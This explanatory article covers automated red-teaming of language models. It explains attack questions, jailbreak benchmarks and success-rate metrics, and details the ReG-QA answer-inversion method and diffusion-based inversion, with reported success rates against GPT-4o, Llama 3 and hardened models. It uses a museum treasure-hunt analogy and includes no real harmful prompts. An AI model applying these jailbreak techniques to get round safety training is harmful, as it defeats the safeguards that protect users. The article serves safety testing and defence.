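# Automatically generating attack questions to test the safety of aligned language models

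## What an attack question is and what has to be decided before a test

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Companies use these models in chatbots, search tools and coding assistants, and train them to refuse requests for harmful material. An attack question is a fluent, ordinary-language prompt that a tester generates to check whether the model still refuses when such a request is worded differently. If the model gives a harmful answer, the prompt counts as a jailbreak, which is any prompt that gets a model to give a reply its developers trained it not to give. People wrote these prompts by hand at first, but since 2022 researchers have increasingly used other language models to write them.

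### How a model learns to refuse

A model first learns from a very large body of web text, and that text, as Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, point out, contains a substantial amount of objectionable content. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means they continue its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches refusal. In the simplest version, developers mix ordinary requests and good answers with harmful requests and refusals, and adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

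$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the reply the developers want, $D$ is the mixed data, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to each token of that reply, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss falls as the wanted replies, including refusals, become more probable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that if refusals make up about 5% of the data, that is often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts.

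Reinforcement learning from human feedback involves more steps. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed people two replies at each turn of a conversation and asked which was more harmful. They used these choices to train a preference model that scores replies for harmlessness, then trained the chatbot to produce replies that score well. OpenAI has since moved away from yes-or-no refusal. GPT-5's training, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards helpfulness, so that the model can answer the safe part of a request.

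Safety training doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the rule its developers had in mind. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, found that it teaches models to react to particular cues in the wording of the training requests, and that some of those cues are harmless. They were concerned with the innocent requests that models refuse as a result, but models may also answer harmful requests that lack the cues. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three training methods on three open models and found that none made refusal robust inside the network while also preserving general ability and leaving the behaviour easy to correct.

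### Red teaming and the reasons to automate it

The US military coined the term "red team" for members of its own forces who played the enemy in war games, with red standing for the Soviet Union. Computer security adopted the term, and AI developers borrowed it from there. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Many people use the term more loosely. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, notes that to them an AI red team is simply a group that tries to make a model produce unwanted output. Security practitioners tend to mean a broader process. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), for example, sets out eight phases, from planning to remediation. Attack questions serve the narrower activity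 of trying to make a model produce unwanted output.

Doing this by hand may cost less than one would guess. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers, who carried out 38,961 attacks. Most earned $7.50 to $9.50 per five conversations. At that rate, the whole collection would cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000, not counting the researchers' time.

Coverage looks like the harder problem. About 80% of those attacks came from about 50 workers, so the collection reflects what they thought of trying. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, argue that manual testing cannot explore the full range of situations a model might meet. The standard example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but missed the one that users exploited to make Tay send racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers.

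*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposed the loop that most later work follows. One model writes questions, the model under test replies, and a classifier picks out the harmful replies. The first and simplest version produced half a million questions, of which 18,444 drew offensive replies from a DeepMind chatbot. The paper presented this method as a complement to human testers, and its data support using both. Of the human-written questions used for comparison, 36% were themselves offensive, against 2.3% of the machine-written questions from the simplest version, which suggests that people and models probe different weaknesses.

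Red-teaming can also harm testers, who have to play the malicious user repeatedly and read the replies. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) collects reports of moral injury, impaired sleep, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. It is unclear how common these effects are. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that little empirical research exists, and the workers in the Anthropic study, who had clear warnings and a free choice of topic, mostly enjoyed the task. Automation reduces the exposure, but somebody still has to read a sample of the replies to check the scoring.

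### The parts of an automated test

Suppose a museum runs a treasure hunt and hides the prize behind the ship's clock in the maritime gallery. The museum's chatbot can use the staff handbook, which includes the hiding place, but the museum has trained it to refuse anyone who asks where the prize is.

The tester starts with a seed question, a plainly "harmful" request that the chatbot normally refuses, such as "Where is the treasure-hunt prize?" An attacker model turns this into attack questions, such as "Which gallery do families end up in when they finish the treasure hunt?" The chatbot is the target model. A judge, which may be a person, a keyword list or another model, checks whether each reply reveals the prize's location. The query budget is the maximum number of prompts the attack may send to the target for one seed question, for example 50.

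Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, write the task compactly. For a harmful goal $G$, find a prompt $P$ such that

$$\text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P), G) = \text{True}, \qquad P \in \mathcal{T}^*$$

where $\mathcal{T}^*$ is the set of all token sequences of any length. The formula leaves almost everything open. It does not settle what belongs in $G$, what the tester may see of the model, or whether $P$ has to make sense.

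### Which harm counts

The museum has to decide before the test whether a reply that the prize is "somewhere on the ground floor" counts as a failure, because afterwards the museum will be tempted to decide in its own favour.

Published tests differ in how they decide what counts as harmful. Ganguli and colleagues left "harmful" undefined and relied on their workers' judgement. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 condense the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then wrote requests that they judged would break laws or widely held norms. They also ensured that a significant portion asked for something a search engine could not easily supply. Chao and colleagues aligned their list with OpenAI's policies alone. They concede that companies may disagree about some borderline requests, so a score on such a list partly measures agreement with one company's rules.

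Newer training adds a complication. A model with safe-completion training may reply at length and still give nothing harmful away, so a tester can no longer treat every reply that isn't a refusal as a success. (Judges make other mistakes as well.)

### What the tester can see and how often they can ask

A tester may see only the chatbot's replies, as any museum visitor does. This is often called black-box access. Some interfaces also return output probabilities, so the tester can see that a rewording made an answer beginning "The prize is behind" more likely, even though the chatbot still refused, and can keep revising in that direction. A tester who has the weights (white-box access) can calculate which change to the prompt would help most. A tester who has no access to the target while writing can make the prompts on another model and rely on transfer, meaning that prompts work on a model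 not used to make them.

These levels of access support different conclusions. Any customer could come across a failure that was found from replies alone. A failure that required the weights to find is still a real weakness that a developer will want to know about, but an outsider may have no practical way to trigger it.

Access also affects how many queries to budget for. In the tests by Chao and colleagues, an attack that has a second model rewrite the prompts averaged between 30 and 88 queries per request, depending on the target. A search over individual tokens, which uses the weights, took about 256,000. A third attack, which uses output probabilities, averaged 2 queries against one open model, not counting those spent beforehand on preparing its template and starting text.

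### Fluent, natural, or neither

Perez and colleagues asked for well-formed language, so that the failures they found would resemble ones real users might run into. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) also ask for natural content, because a prompt can be grammatical and still be something nobody would write except to trick a chatbot. They illustrate the difference by drawing regions of text, one mostly inside the other.

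| Region | What it holds | Museum example |
|---|---|---|
| R4 | All text, with or without meaning | The seed question followed by a string of random word fragments |
| R3 | Text that has meaning | A long request to act out a scene in which a pirate tells the crew where the prize is |
| R2 | Natural text, for which the pre-training data stand in | "Which gallery do families end up in when they finish the treasure hunt?" |
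| R1 | Text close to the safety-training data | "Could you tell me where the treasure-hunt prize is?" |
| R0 | The safety-training data | "Where is the treasure-hunt prize?" |

R0 need not lie wholly inside R2, because requests that developers wrote for safety training may not resemble anything on the web. A tester who sets no condition on the wording searches all of R4. Token-level search, which changes individual tokens to make a harmful reply more likely, usually produces unreadable strings in R4. Requiring fluency narrows the search to R3, and requiring natural content narrows it to R2.

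The right region to test depends on the concern. A harmful reply to an R2 question means that safety training failed on a natural question, with no trickery involved. But a determined attacker has no reason to stay inside R2, and a model that passes there may still give a harmful reply when the request is framed as a pirate scene. The stand-in for "natural" is also less exact than the diagram suggests, because users have posted hand-made jailbreaks online since 2022, and some of them have presumably entered the pre-training data of later models.

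Natural text alone is too wide a target, because the question also has to concern the seed's subject. Addepalli and colleagues handle this with an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For a seed question $x$ and a limit $\varepsilon$, the permitted attack questions are

$$\mathcal{T}_{x,\varepsilon} = \{x' : x' \in \mathcal{D}_{nat} \ \text{and}\ 1 - \cos(\text{Enc}(x), \text{Enc}(x')) < \varepsilon\}$$

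$\mathcal{D}_{nat}$ is the set of natural prompts, Enc is the embedding model, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but this example uses two. If the seed has the vector (1, 0) and an attack question has (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8 and the distance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The question is allowed if $\varepsilon$ = 0.3. A question about the café's opening hours, at (0.1, 0.995), has a distance of 0.9, which is too far to be allowed.

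The limit matters because their judge compares each reply with the attack question, not with the seed. Without the limit, a question could drift to another harmful subject and still count as a success. Their headline success rates include questions at any distance from the seed, and they apply the limit in a separate analysis. In that analysis, the success rate against GPT-3.5 was close to 80% at a cosine similarity of 0.7 and fell as they required greater similarity. Someone could also craft a prompt whose embedding is close to the seed's but whose meaning is different. Their own method, which works backwards from harmful answers, does not use the embedding model to generate questions, which removes the incentive to produce such prompts.

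### Counting successes

Attack success rate can mean two things, and papers do not always make clear which. Mazeika and colleagues define it over prompts. For a harmful behaviour $y$ and $N$ test prompts $x_1, \ldots, x_N$, it is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c(f(x_i), y)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the target's reply and $c$ is 1 if the judge finds the behaviour in it and 0 otherwise. Many other studies count seed questions, and call a seed broken if any of its attack questions works. The m-of-n success rate makes the second kind explicit: it is the share of seed questions for which at least m of n generated questions succeed.

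Say the museum has four secrets, and the attacker model writes ten questions for each.

| Seed question asks for | Successful questions out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The prize's hiding place | 6 |
| The code for its box | 1 |
| The answer to the last riddle | 0 |
| What the prize is | 3 |

Ten of the 40 prompts succeeded, so the rate over prompts is 25%. Three of the four seeds produced at least one success, so the 1-of-10 rate is 75%. The 3-of-10 rate is 50%, and the 5-of-10 rate is 25%. All four figures describe the same chatbot on the same day. The 1-of-n rate cannot fall as the attacker adds questions, so a 1-of-1,000 result from one study is not comparable with a 1-of-10 result from another.

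The tester also has to set how randomly the model picks its words and how long its replies can be. Models normally pick words with some randomness, so the same question may fail on one try and work on the next. Many tests switch this randomness off. The maximum reply length can shift the success rate by up to 30%, as Mazeika and colleagues found for the keyword-matching scores of earlier work. They set it at 512 tokens, while JailbreakBench uses 150 by default.

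### The common seed sets

Most studies take their seed questions from one of three public lists. Zou and colleagues released AdvBench in 2023, with 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions (later papers count 520 instructions). HarmBench followed in February 2024 with 510 behaviours in seven categories, 400 of them text-only and 110 involving images. JailbreakBench, released in April 2024, has 100 behaviours in ten categories. Of these, 55% are new and the rest come from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition. JailbreakBench also pairs each behaviour with a harmless request on the same topic, to catch models that refuse too much.

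In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that more than 45% of AdvBench's entries are near-identical to another entry, at a similarity threshold of 0.95. Both AdvBench and HarmBench also rely on words that make bad intent obvious. When Golchin and Wetter rewrote the AdvBench requests without those words, the mean attack success rate over ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. The rewrites changed more than single words, so the increase overstates the effect of vocabulary alone, but it shows that a low success rate on the original wording is weak evidence about other wordings.

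Newer models may also have trained on these lists. Addepalli and colleagues tested six models on the unmodified JailbreakBench seeds. GPT-4o, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 72B refused every one with randomness off, while three other models, including GPT-3.5, answered between 11% and 35%. They infer that the seeds may be in the newer models' training data, but better safety training in general would produce the same pattern. Such lists have been used in training, though, as in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), where researchers built safety-training data for Gemma and Gemini models from HarmBench.

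Safety filters, the separate models that screen prompts, show a similar gap. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them, and the accuracy of the best overall fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones. Memorised benchmarks are only one possible cause, because the new prompts were also different in kind, with many written to look like business or research requests. A memorised seed is less of a problem for attack questions, because the test needs a seed that the target refuses. If the target refuses because it was trained on that exact sentence, the attack questions measure how far the effect of that training extends beyond it.

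## Turning harmful answers back into questions

A tester who wants new wordings of a seed question can ask a language model to paraphrase it, but the results tend to stay close to the original because the model has nothing else to work from. Answer inversion instead starts from a harmful answer and generates questions that would lead to it. Addepalli and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, have one model generate answers to the seed question and another generate questions that would lead to those answers. They call their method Response Guided Question Augmentation, or ReG-QA.

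### From one question to a thousand

The first step needs a model that will answer the seed question. Addepalli and colleagues used a version of Google's PaLM 2 without safety training and asked it for 100 answers of about 200 words each. They dropped answers that were below a minimum length (for example, 100 tokens) or that a judge model did not classify as toxic.

They then gave each remaining answer to GPT-4o, a safety-trained model, and asked it for ten varied questions that the answer would fit. The instruction was short and plain, and did not mention jailbreaks, suggest a disguise or ask for anything persuasive. A final filter removed questions that repeated or overlapped with others.

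Generating 100 answers per seed and ten questions per answer should give 1,000 questions per seed. But the PaLM 2 model repeated itself and produced only about 26 distinct answers per seed, with a standard deviation of 21. The team reused these answers until every seed had 1,000 different questions, an average of nearly 40 per distinct answer. The target model takes no part in this process and receives only the finished questions.

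Suppose the museum still has a copy of its chatbot from before it was trained to keep the secret. When someone asks where the prize is, the old copy replies that families finish the hunt in the maritime gallery, and that the prize is on the shelf behind the ship's clock, in a box with a four-digit code. A second model reads this reply and writes questions that it would answer.

| Detail in the answer | Question it leads to |
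|---|---|
| Families finish in the maritime gallery | "Which gallery do families end up in when they finish the treasure hunt?" |
| The shelf behind the ship's clock | "What is on the shelf behind the ship's clock?" |
| The four-digit code | "What do visitors need the four-digit code for?" |

The seed question doesn't mention a gallery, clock or code, so a paraphraser given only the seed can write "Where have you hidden the prize?" but nothing prompts it to mention a clock. The museum trained its chatbot on examples of people asking where the prize is, and perhaps none of those mentioned a clock either.

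Addepalli and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified picture in which a safety-trained model is a model that would answer anything, with a filter in front of it that screens questions. Certain words in the seed trigger the filter. Paraphrases keep those words or close equivalents, so they still trigger it. Questions built from answers mix in other words, and the combination can fall outside the filter's training data. This is an intuition that they did not measure inside a model, but it is consistent with the finding by Xue and colleagues that refusal is tied to particular cues in the training requests.

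### The inversion written as a probability

Bayes' rule shows which questions the second step should favour. For a question $q$ and a fixed answer $a$,

$$p(q \mid a) = \frac{p(a \mid q)\,p(q)}{p(a)} \propto p(a \mid q)\,p(q)$$

$p(a \mid q)$ is the probability that the question would receive this answer, and $p(q)$ is the probability that anyone would ask the question. The denominator $p(a)$ is the same for every question, so it does not affect the ranking. The table uses invented figures for the museum's answer about the clock.

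| Candidate question | $p(q)$ | $p(a \mid q)$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is the treasure-hunt prize?" | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.000020 |
| "What is on the shelf behind the ship's clock?" | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.000030 |
| "When does the café close?" | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |
| A string of word fragments that happens to trigger the answer | 0.000000001 | 0.5 | 0.0000000005 |

If these were the only candidates, the clock question would get 60% of the probability and the seed question 40%. People ask about the clock less often, but when they do, this answer is much more likely to follow. The garbled string triggers the answer half the time but gets almost no probability, because nobody would write it. The factor $p(q)$ keeps the questions natural without a separate rule about fluency.

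These probabilities describe ordinary text, in which people who ask a question usually get an answer. A safety-trained chatbot departs from them by refusing the seed question. ReG-QA finds a failure when the chatbot does not also refuse another question for which the product of these probabilities is high.

Leaving out the filters, the chance that the whole procedure turns a seed $q$ into a new question $q'$ is

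$$p(q' \mid q) = \sum_a p_U(a \mid q)\, p_W(q' \mid a)$$

where $U$ is the model without safety training and $W$ is the model that writes the questions. The sum runs over all possible answers, so a wider range of answers gives a wider range of questions. The target model appears nowhere in the formula, which is why the same questions can serve to test any number of models.

GPT-4o reads an answer and an instruction and predicts the next token as usual, without calculating any of this, so the questions only approximate draws from $p(q \mid a)$. In *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, which shares most of its authors with the ReG-QA study, Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) trained a model to learn the inversion directly by reversing the order of the tokens in its training text. Answers then came before questions, and the model learned to continue from an answer to its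 question. In *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, a talk on the ReG-QA work, Addepalli mentions that a reverse-order model also produces natural jailbreaks, but gives no success rate for it.

### How often the questions worked

The seeds were the 100 behaviours in JailbreakBench. For comparison, Addepalli and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase each seed, ten versions at a time, until they had 1,000 paraphrases. GPT-4o wrote both sets, which were the same size and had the same judge. The sets differed in whether GPT-4o worked from the seed or from answers to it.

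In the main experiment, the target models ran at their default randomness and received every question four times. A question counted as a success if at least three of the four replies were harmful. Under that rule, the 1-of-1,000 success rate for ReG-QA was 82% on GPT-4 and 93% on GPT-3.5, against 41% and 66% for paraphrasing. On Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, the rate was 82% for ReG-QA and 36% for paraphrasing. The rates depend somewhat on the rule. On GPT-3.5, the ReG-QA rate was 99% when each question was tried once and needed one harmful reply, and 88% when all four replies had to be harmful.

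ReG-QA's advantage over paraphrasing varied by subject. Each JailbreakBench category has ten seeds, so a single seed changes a category's rate by ten points. On GPT-4, paraphrases broke one of the ten physical-harm seeds, and ReG-QA broke all ten. Disinformation seeds were the hardest to break, with ReG-QA breaking three of ten on GPT-4 and five on Gemma 2 27B. On GPT-3.5, paraphrases already broke all ten privacy seeds, so ReG-QA could not improve on them.

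A second experiment tested six models with randomness turned off and one try per question. The table shows the share of seeds for which at least 1, 10 or 100 of the 1,000 questions succeeded, and the average number of successes per seed.

| Target model | Seed question itself | ReG-QA: 1 / 10 / 100 of 1,000 | Paraphrasing: 1 / 10 / 100 of 1,000 | Average successes, ReG-QA | Average successes, paraphrasing |
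|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 89% / 68% / 8% | 67% / 38% / 6% | 36 | 22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 91% / 50% / 2% | 53% / 24% / 4% | 19 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 89% / 68% / 13% | 68% / 33% / 8% | 45 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 99% / 89% / 53% | 92% / 84% / 69% | 123 | 264 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 11% | 96% / 76% / 27% | 88% / 80% / 48% | 71 | 182 |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 97% / 79% / 40% | 91% / 90% / 75% | 95 | 357 |

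The three newer models refused every seed question, and asking each seed 100 times with some randomness produced harmful answers for only 2% or 3% of them. So the successes came from the new wording and not from luck with the old one. They were also rare. Only about 36 in 1,000 questions worked on GPT-4o, so a museum that tried just ten could easily conclude that its chatbot was safe.

In the talk, Addepalli summarizes the result as safety training does "generalize partly, but not completely". The table supports both parts of this claim, although the 1-of-1,000 column makes the incomplete generalization more noticeable.

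Paraphrasing does better on the three weaker models than the headline result suggests. It is ahead at the 100-of-1,000 level on all of them, and on Mistral 7B it produced almost four times as many successes per seed. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that these models had not trained on many of the seed questions. If a model has learned a refusal only weakly, a small change of wording is enough to get past it, and a paraphrase keeps the whole harmful request. A question made from an answer often asks about one part of it, and may be too mild to draw a harmful reply.

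The division between newer and weaker models is imperfect. Paraphrasing is also ahead on Gemma 2 9B at the 100-of-1,000 level, by 4% to 2%, though that is a difference of only two seeds. On GPT-4o, paraphrasing averaged 22 successes per seed with a standard deviation of 60. A few seeds evidently produced many successful paraphrases while most produced hardly any. ReG-QA averaged 36 with a standard deviation of 43, so its successes were spread more evenly across seeds. That spread is useful for finding weak spots across many subjects, but paraphrases may work as well for collecting many failing examples on one weak subject.

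The choice of models made little difference to the results. Addepalli and colleagues replaced both PaLM 2 and GPT-4o with Gemini-based models that had no safety training, and stopped filtering answers by length. Against Gemma 2 9B, the 1-, 10- and 100-of-1,000 rates were 86%, 39% and 3%, compared with 91%, 50% and 2% in the original set-up. Dropping the toxicity filter as well gave 88%, 37% and 3%. The average number of successes was about 19 in all three set-ups. The Gemini-based models already wrote detailed and relevant answers, so the filters had little to remove.

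### Two counts for GPT-3.5 that disagree

The paper's chart of successes on GPT-3.5 does not match its table. The chart shows 3.3 successes per 100 queries for ReG-QA and 1.6 for paraphrasing. The table lists 123 successes per 1,000 questions for ReG-QA, which would be 12.3 per 100, nearly four times the chart's figure. More seriously, paraphrasing leads ReG-QA by 264 to 123 in the table but trails it in the chart.

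The repeated tries may account for part of the gap. If the chart counts each of the four tries as a query, 1,000 questions make 4,000 queries, and 123 successes are 3.1 per 100 queries, close to the charted 3.3. But the same calculation gives 6.6 for paraphrasing, about four times its charted figure.

Paraphrases may succeed less reliably, in which case a rule requiring three harmful replies out of four would remove more of them. The rates per seed are consistent with this. From the one-try experiment to the four-try experiment, paraphrasing fell from 92% to 66%, while ReG-QA fell only from 99% to 93%. Addepalli and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. ReG-QA succeeded on more GPT-3.5 seeds in both experiments, but it is unclear which method gives more successes per question on that model.

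### Refusing to answer and refusing to ask

GPT-4o refused all 100 seed questions, but when Addepalli and colleagues showed it harmful answers to those questions, it wrote questions to match. They conclude that safety training on going from question to answer does not carry over to going from answer to question. They compare this to the "reversal curse", a known weakness in which a model that learns "A is B" fails to learn "B is A", and call for further investigation.

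The observation is useful to testers, who can evidently get good attack questions from a capable commercial model. The explanation is less well supported, because GPT-4o also wrote 1,000 paraphrases of every seed, a task that does not involve turning an answer into a question. The model seems to have been willing to write questions about harmful subjects regardless of what it was given.

OpenAI may also not have intended GPT-4o's safety training to extend from harmful answers to questions. A question is not a set of instructions, and teachers, moderators and safety testers all have reason to want questions about harmful subjects. If OpenAI trained GPT-4o to withhold harmful information but not questions, then the questions worked as jailbreaks because of a fault in the models that answered them.

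The comparison with the reversal curse is loose for another reason. A model prompted with an answer produces a question through the same forward prediction it uses for every other task.

A later study suggests that some models write such questions more readily than others. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, Lüdke and colleagues (2025) asked the safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3 8B to paraphrase the JailbreakBench seeds, and it refused a significant fraction of them. A variant with its safety training undone complied more often, and its paraphrases succeeded as attacks for more of the seeds on every model they tried.

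The experiment with Gemini-based models offers weak, indirect evidence that safety training did not make GPT-4o's questions less effective. If it had, a question-writing model without such training should have produced more successful attacks, and it did not. But the experiment also changed the model that wrote the answers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of safety training. There is still no test that gives several safety-trained models the same harmful material in both directions, from question to answer and from answer to question, and counts the refusals.

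### Whether the question is still about the same thing

Each step of ReG-QA can drift from the seed question. An answer about the prize may mention that the ship's clock is valuable and has no alarm, and a question written from that answer may ask about the alarm. If the chatbot replies, the museum has a different problem from the one the seed was about. Because the judge never sees the seed, it would record a success under "prize location".

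The judge's instructions partly protect against questions that drift off subject. The judge counts a reply as safe if the question it answers is not harmful, so a question that drifts to the café cannot count as a successful attack, but one that drifts to another harmful subject still can.

The similarity limit gives some idea of how far the questions drifted from their seeds. ReG-QA kept a clear lead over paraphrasing among questions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the seed, where its success rate on GPT-3.5 was still about 80%. This is a little surprising, since paraphrases are good at staying close to the seed. Over the full sets, the ReG-QA questions were more varied and the paraphrases were closer to the seeds. The difference was smaller among the questions that succeeded against GPT-3.5.

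These results make it unlikely that drift explains most of the successes, but they don't rule it out, because a similarity score of 0.7 doesn't guarantee that a question still asks for what the seed did. "Where was the prize hidden last year?" shares nearly all its words with the seed, but answering it wouldn't reveal where the prize is now. A direct check would be to judge every reply again, this time against the seed question, which requires no new queries to the target.

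Work on other attacks gives some reason to do so. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) examined why attacks that hide a request inside a scenario or other extra material failed. Usually, the reply did not help with the original request because the extra material diverted the model, and what it wrote about the harmful part was short or vague. ReG-QA questions do not have this padding. They average 101 characters, compared with 86 for the seeds. They are more likely to be too narrow. A chatbot that explains what the four-digit code is for has revealed one part of the secret, but a judge that sees only the question about the code will find the reply complete.

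Using inversion for defence has also produced evidence that it usually stays on the subject. Yerram and colleagues generated questions that could have led to a model's replies and passed them to a safety filter. A disguised request may get past the filter, but the question generated from its reply should be plainer. Their filter, built on GPT-3.5, had missed 11 of 43 harmful questions in a human-labelled set. With the reverse-order model and a middling threshold for blocking, the method caught eight of the 11. It also caught about 35% of a set of jailbreak prompts that the filter had let through, while wrongly blocking 2% of easy harmless questions and none of the difficult ones. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024) describes a related defence. The system infers a question from the reply, gives that question to the target model, and withholds the original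 reply if the model refuses to answer.

GPT-4o's resistance to more than 96% of inverted questions suggests that most of them are recognisably harmful. This is why they can expose a harmful request in one study and still get past safety training in another. A filter can work by blocking once several inverted questions have been rejected, while an attacker needs only one that gets through.

### Questions that presuppose the answer

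The question "What is on the shelf behind the ship's clock?" gets the museum's chatbot to reveal the prize, but a visitor who can ask it already knows where to look and has little need to ask. Anyone who has heard of the treasure hunt, however, could ask about the gallery where families finish. ReG-QA produces both kinds of question, and its success rate counts them equally.

Addepalli and colleagues list sensitivity to cues from the answer among the failures they identified in aligned models, and suggest that these cues may explain why their questions are slightly longer than the seeds. Some questions visibly borrow from the answer. One of the successful questions they print asks about a remark found during "the review" without identifying the review, which the original answer had presumably described. A real user would be unlikely to write that without having the document at hand.

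The procedure also requires a model that will answer the seed question. Whoever runs it already has harmful answers, so it is mostly circular as a way to obtain forbidden information. However, a weak model's vague or faulty answer might yield a question that a stronger target answers properly, and someone who never saw the answers could reuse the finished questions.

Addepalli is mainly concerned with ordinary users, who far outnumber malicious ones. In the talk, Addepalli argues that existing tests reveal more about misuse by adversaries than about mistakes that affect ordinary users. For ordinary users, it matters less that a question relies on some prior knowledge, because real people often have partial knowledge. A visitor who noticed staff fussing over the clock might well ask what is behind it. But how often people ask such questions then matters, and the study did not measure that.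 GPT-4o wrote the questions, and the training data served only as a stand-in for what users write.

A tester can deal with much of this by sorting the successful questions by whether they contain information beyond the seed and common knowledge, and reporting a rate for each group. Removing the details borrowed from the answer and asking again would show how much of the success depended on them. The paraphrase baseline does this only crudely, because it also removes everything else the answer contributed.

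### Tests on later models

All eight models in the ReG-QA experiments now have successors from the same developers, but no one appears to have published a replication of the method on newer models. The closest study is by Lüdke and colleagues, who inverted answers with a diffusion language model. Such a model starts with masked positions and fills them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right, so the text it is given can come at the end as easily as at the beginning. Lüdke and colleagues fixed the harmful response that JailbreakBench supplies for each behaviour, placed 64 blank positions in front of it, and let the model fill in the prompt. After each step they restored the response in case the model had altered it. For the museum, this would mean fixing "The prize is behind the ship's clock" and having the model fill in what came before.

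The model they used, LLaDA-MoE, is small and openly available, and they made 2,000 prompts per behaviour without consulting any target. Every behaviour gave way on the standard versions of Phi 4 Mini, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. They also tried three versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained specifically to withstand attacks, and compared inversion with 2,000 paraphrases per behaviour. These are 1-of-2,000 rates:

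| Source of the prompts | Latent adversarial training | Circuit breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion with LLaDA-MoE | 98% | 100% | 88% |
| Paraphrases by Llama 3 without safety training | 59% | 41% | 20% |
| Paraphrases by safety-trained Llama 3 | 34% | 28% | 12% |

This is good support for the ReG-QA study's central claim that working back from an answer finds failures that rewording the question misses. It comes from a different group, which used a different generator and judge. The choice of judge still matters a good deal. With the HarmBench judge, the rate for inversion on the MixAT model dropped from 88% to 45%.

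Lüdke and colleagues also tested GPT-5 at its minimum reasoning setting, with 100 prompts per behaviour. At least one prompt succeeded for 53% of behaviours, compared with 13% for 100 prompts from an attack that randomly scrambles and recapitalises the seed question. GPT-5 is much newer than any model in the ReG-QA study, but OpenAI has since replaced it too, and the test is weak evidence of how it would have done with more reasoning.

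Their paper includes a lower bound on the share $\alpha$ of generated prompts that will work on a given target:

$$\alpha \;\ge\; q(S_{\tau+\varepsilon_2} \mid y^*) - \varepsilon_1$$

Here $y^*$ is the fixed response and $q$ is a reference distribution, which one can think of as the distribution of prompts and responses in text generally. A prompt works if the target's replies to it have an average harmfulness score of at least $\tau$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $\varepsilon_1$ measures how far the generator's prompts depart from the reference, and $\varepsilon_2$ measures how far the target's replies do. The set $S_{\tau+\varepsilon_2}$ contains the prompts whose average score would be at least $\tau+\varepsilon_2$ if replies followed the reference.

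When $\tau$ = 0.5, $\varepsilon_1$ = 0.03 and $\varepsilon_2$ = 0.2, at least 7% of the generated prompts will work if 10% of the prompts that go with the response would score 0.7 or more under the reference. However, safety training is meant to make a model's replies to harmful prompts differ from typical text, which increases $\varepsilon_2$. Once $\varepsilon_2$ exceeds 0.5, the required score is above 1, so no prompt can reach it and the bound guarantees nothing. Lüdke and colleagues accept that safety training shrinks the set of prompts that work, and rely on their experiments to show that some remain.

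The value of $\varepsilon_1$ depends on the generator's training data. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, notes that developers usually filter harmful material out of this data, and that a generator may be unreliable at inverting answers about subjects it wasn't trained on. Results from Lüdke and colleagues fit this. Attacks from a generator called Dream, trained on 580 billion tokens, succeeded on 3%, 39% and 5% of behaviours against the three hardened models, compared with 96%, 98% and 80% for a generator trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. Dream had also begun its training as an ordinary left-to-right model, so the amount of text is probably not the only cause of the difference.

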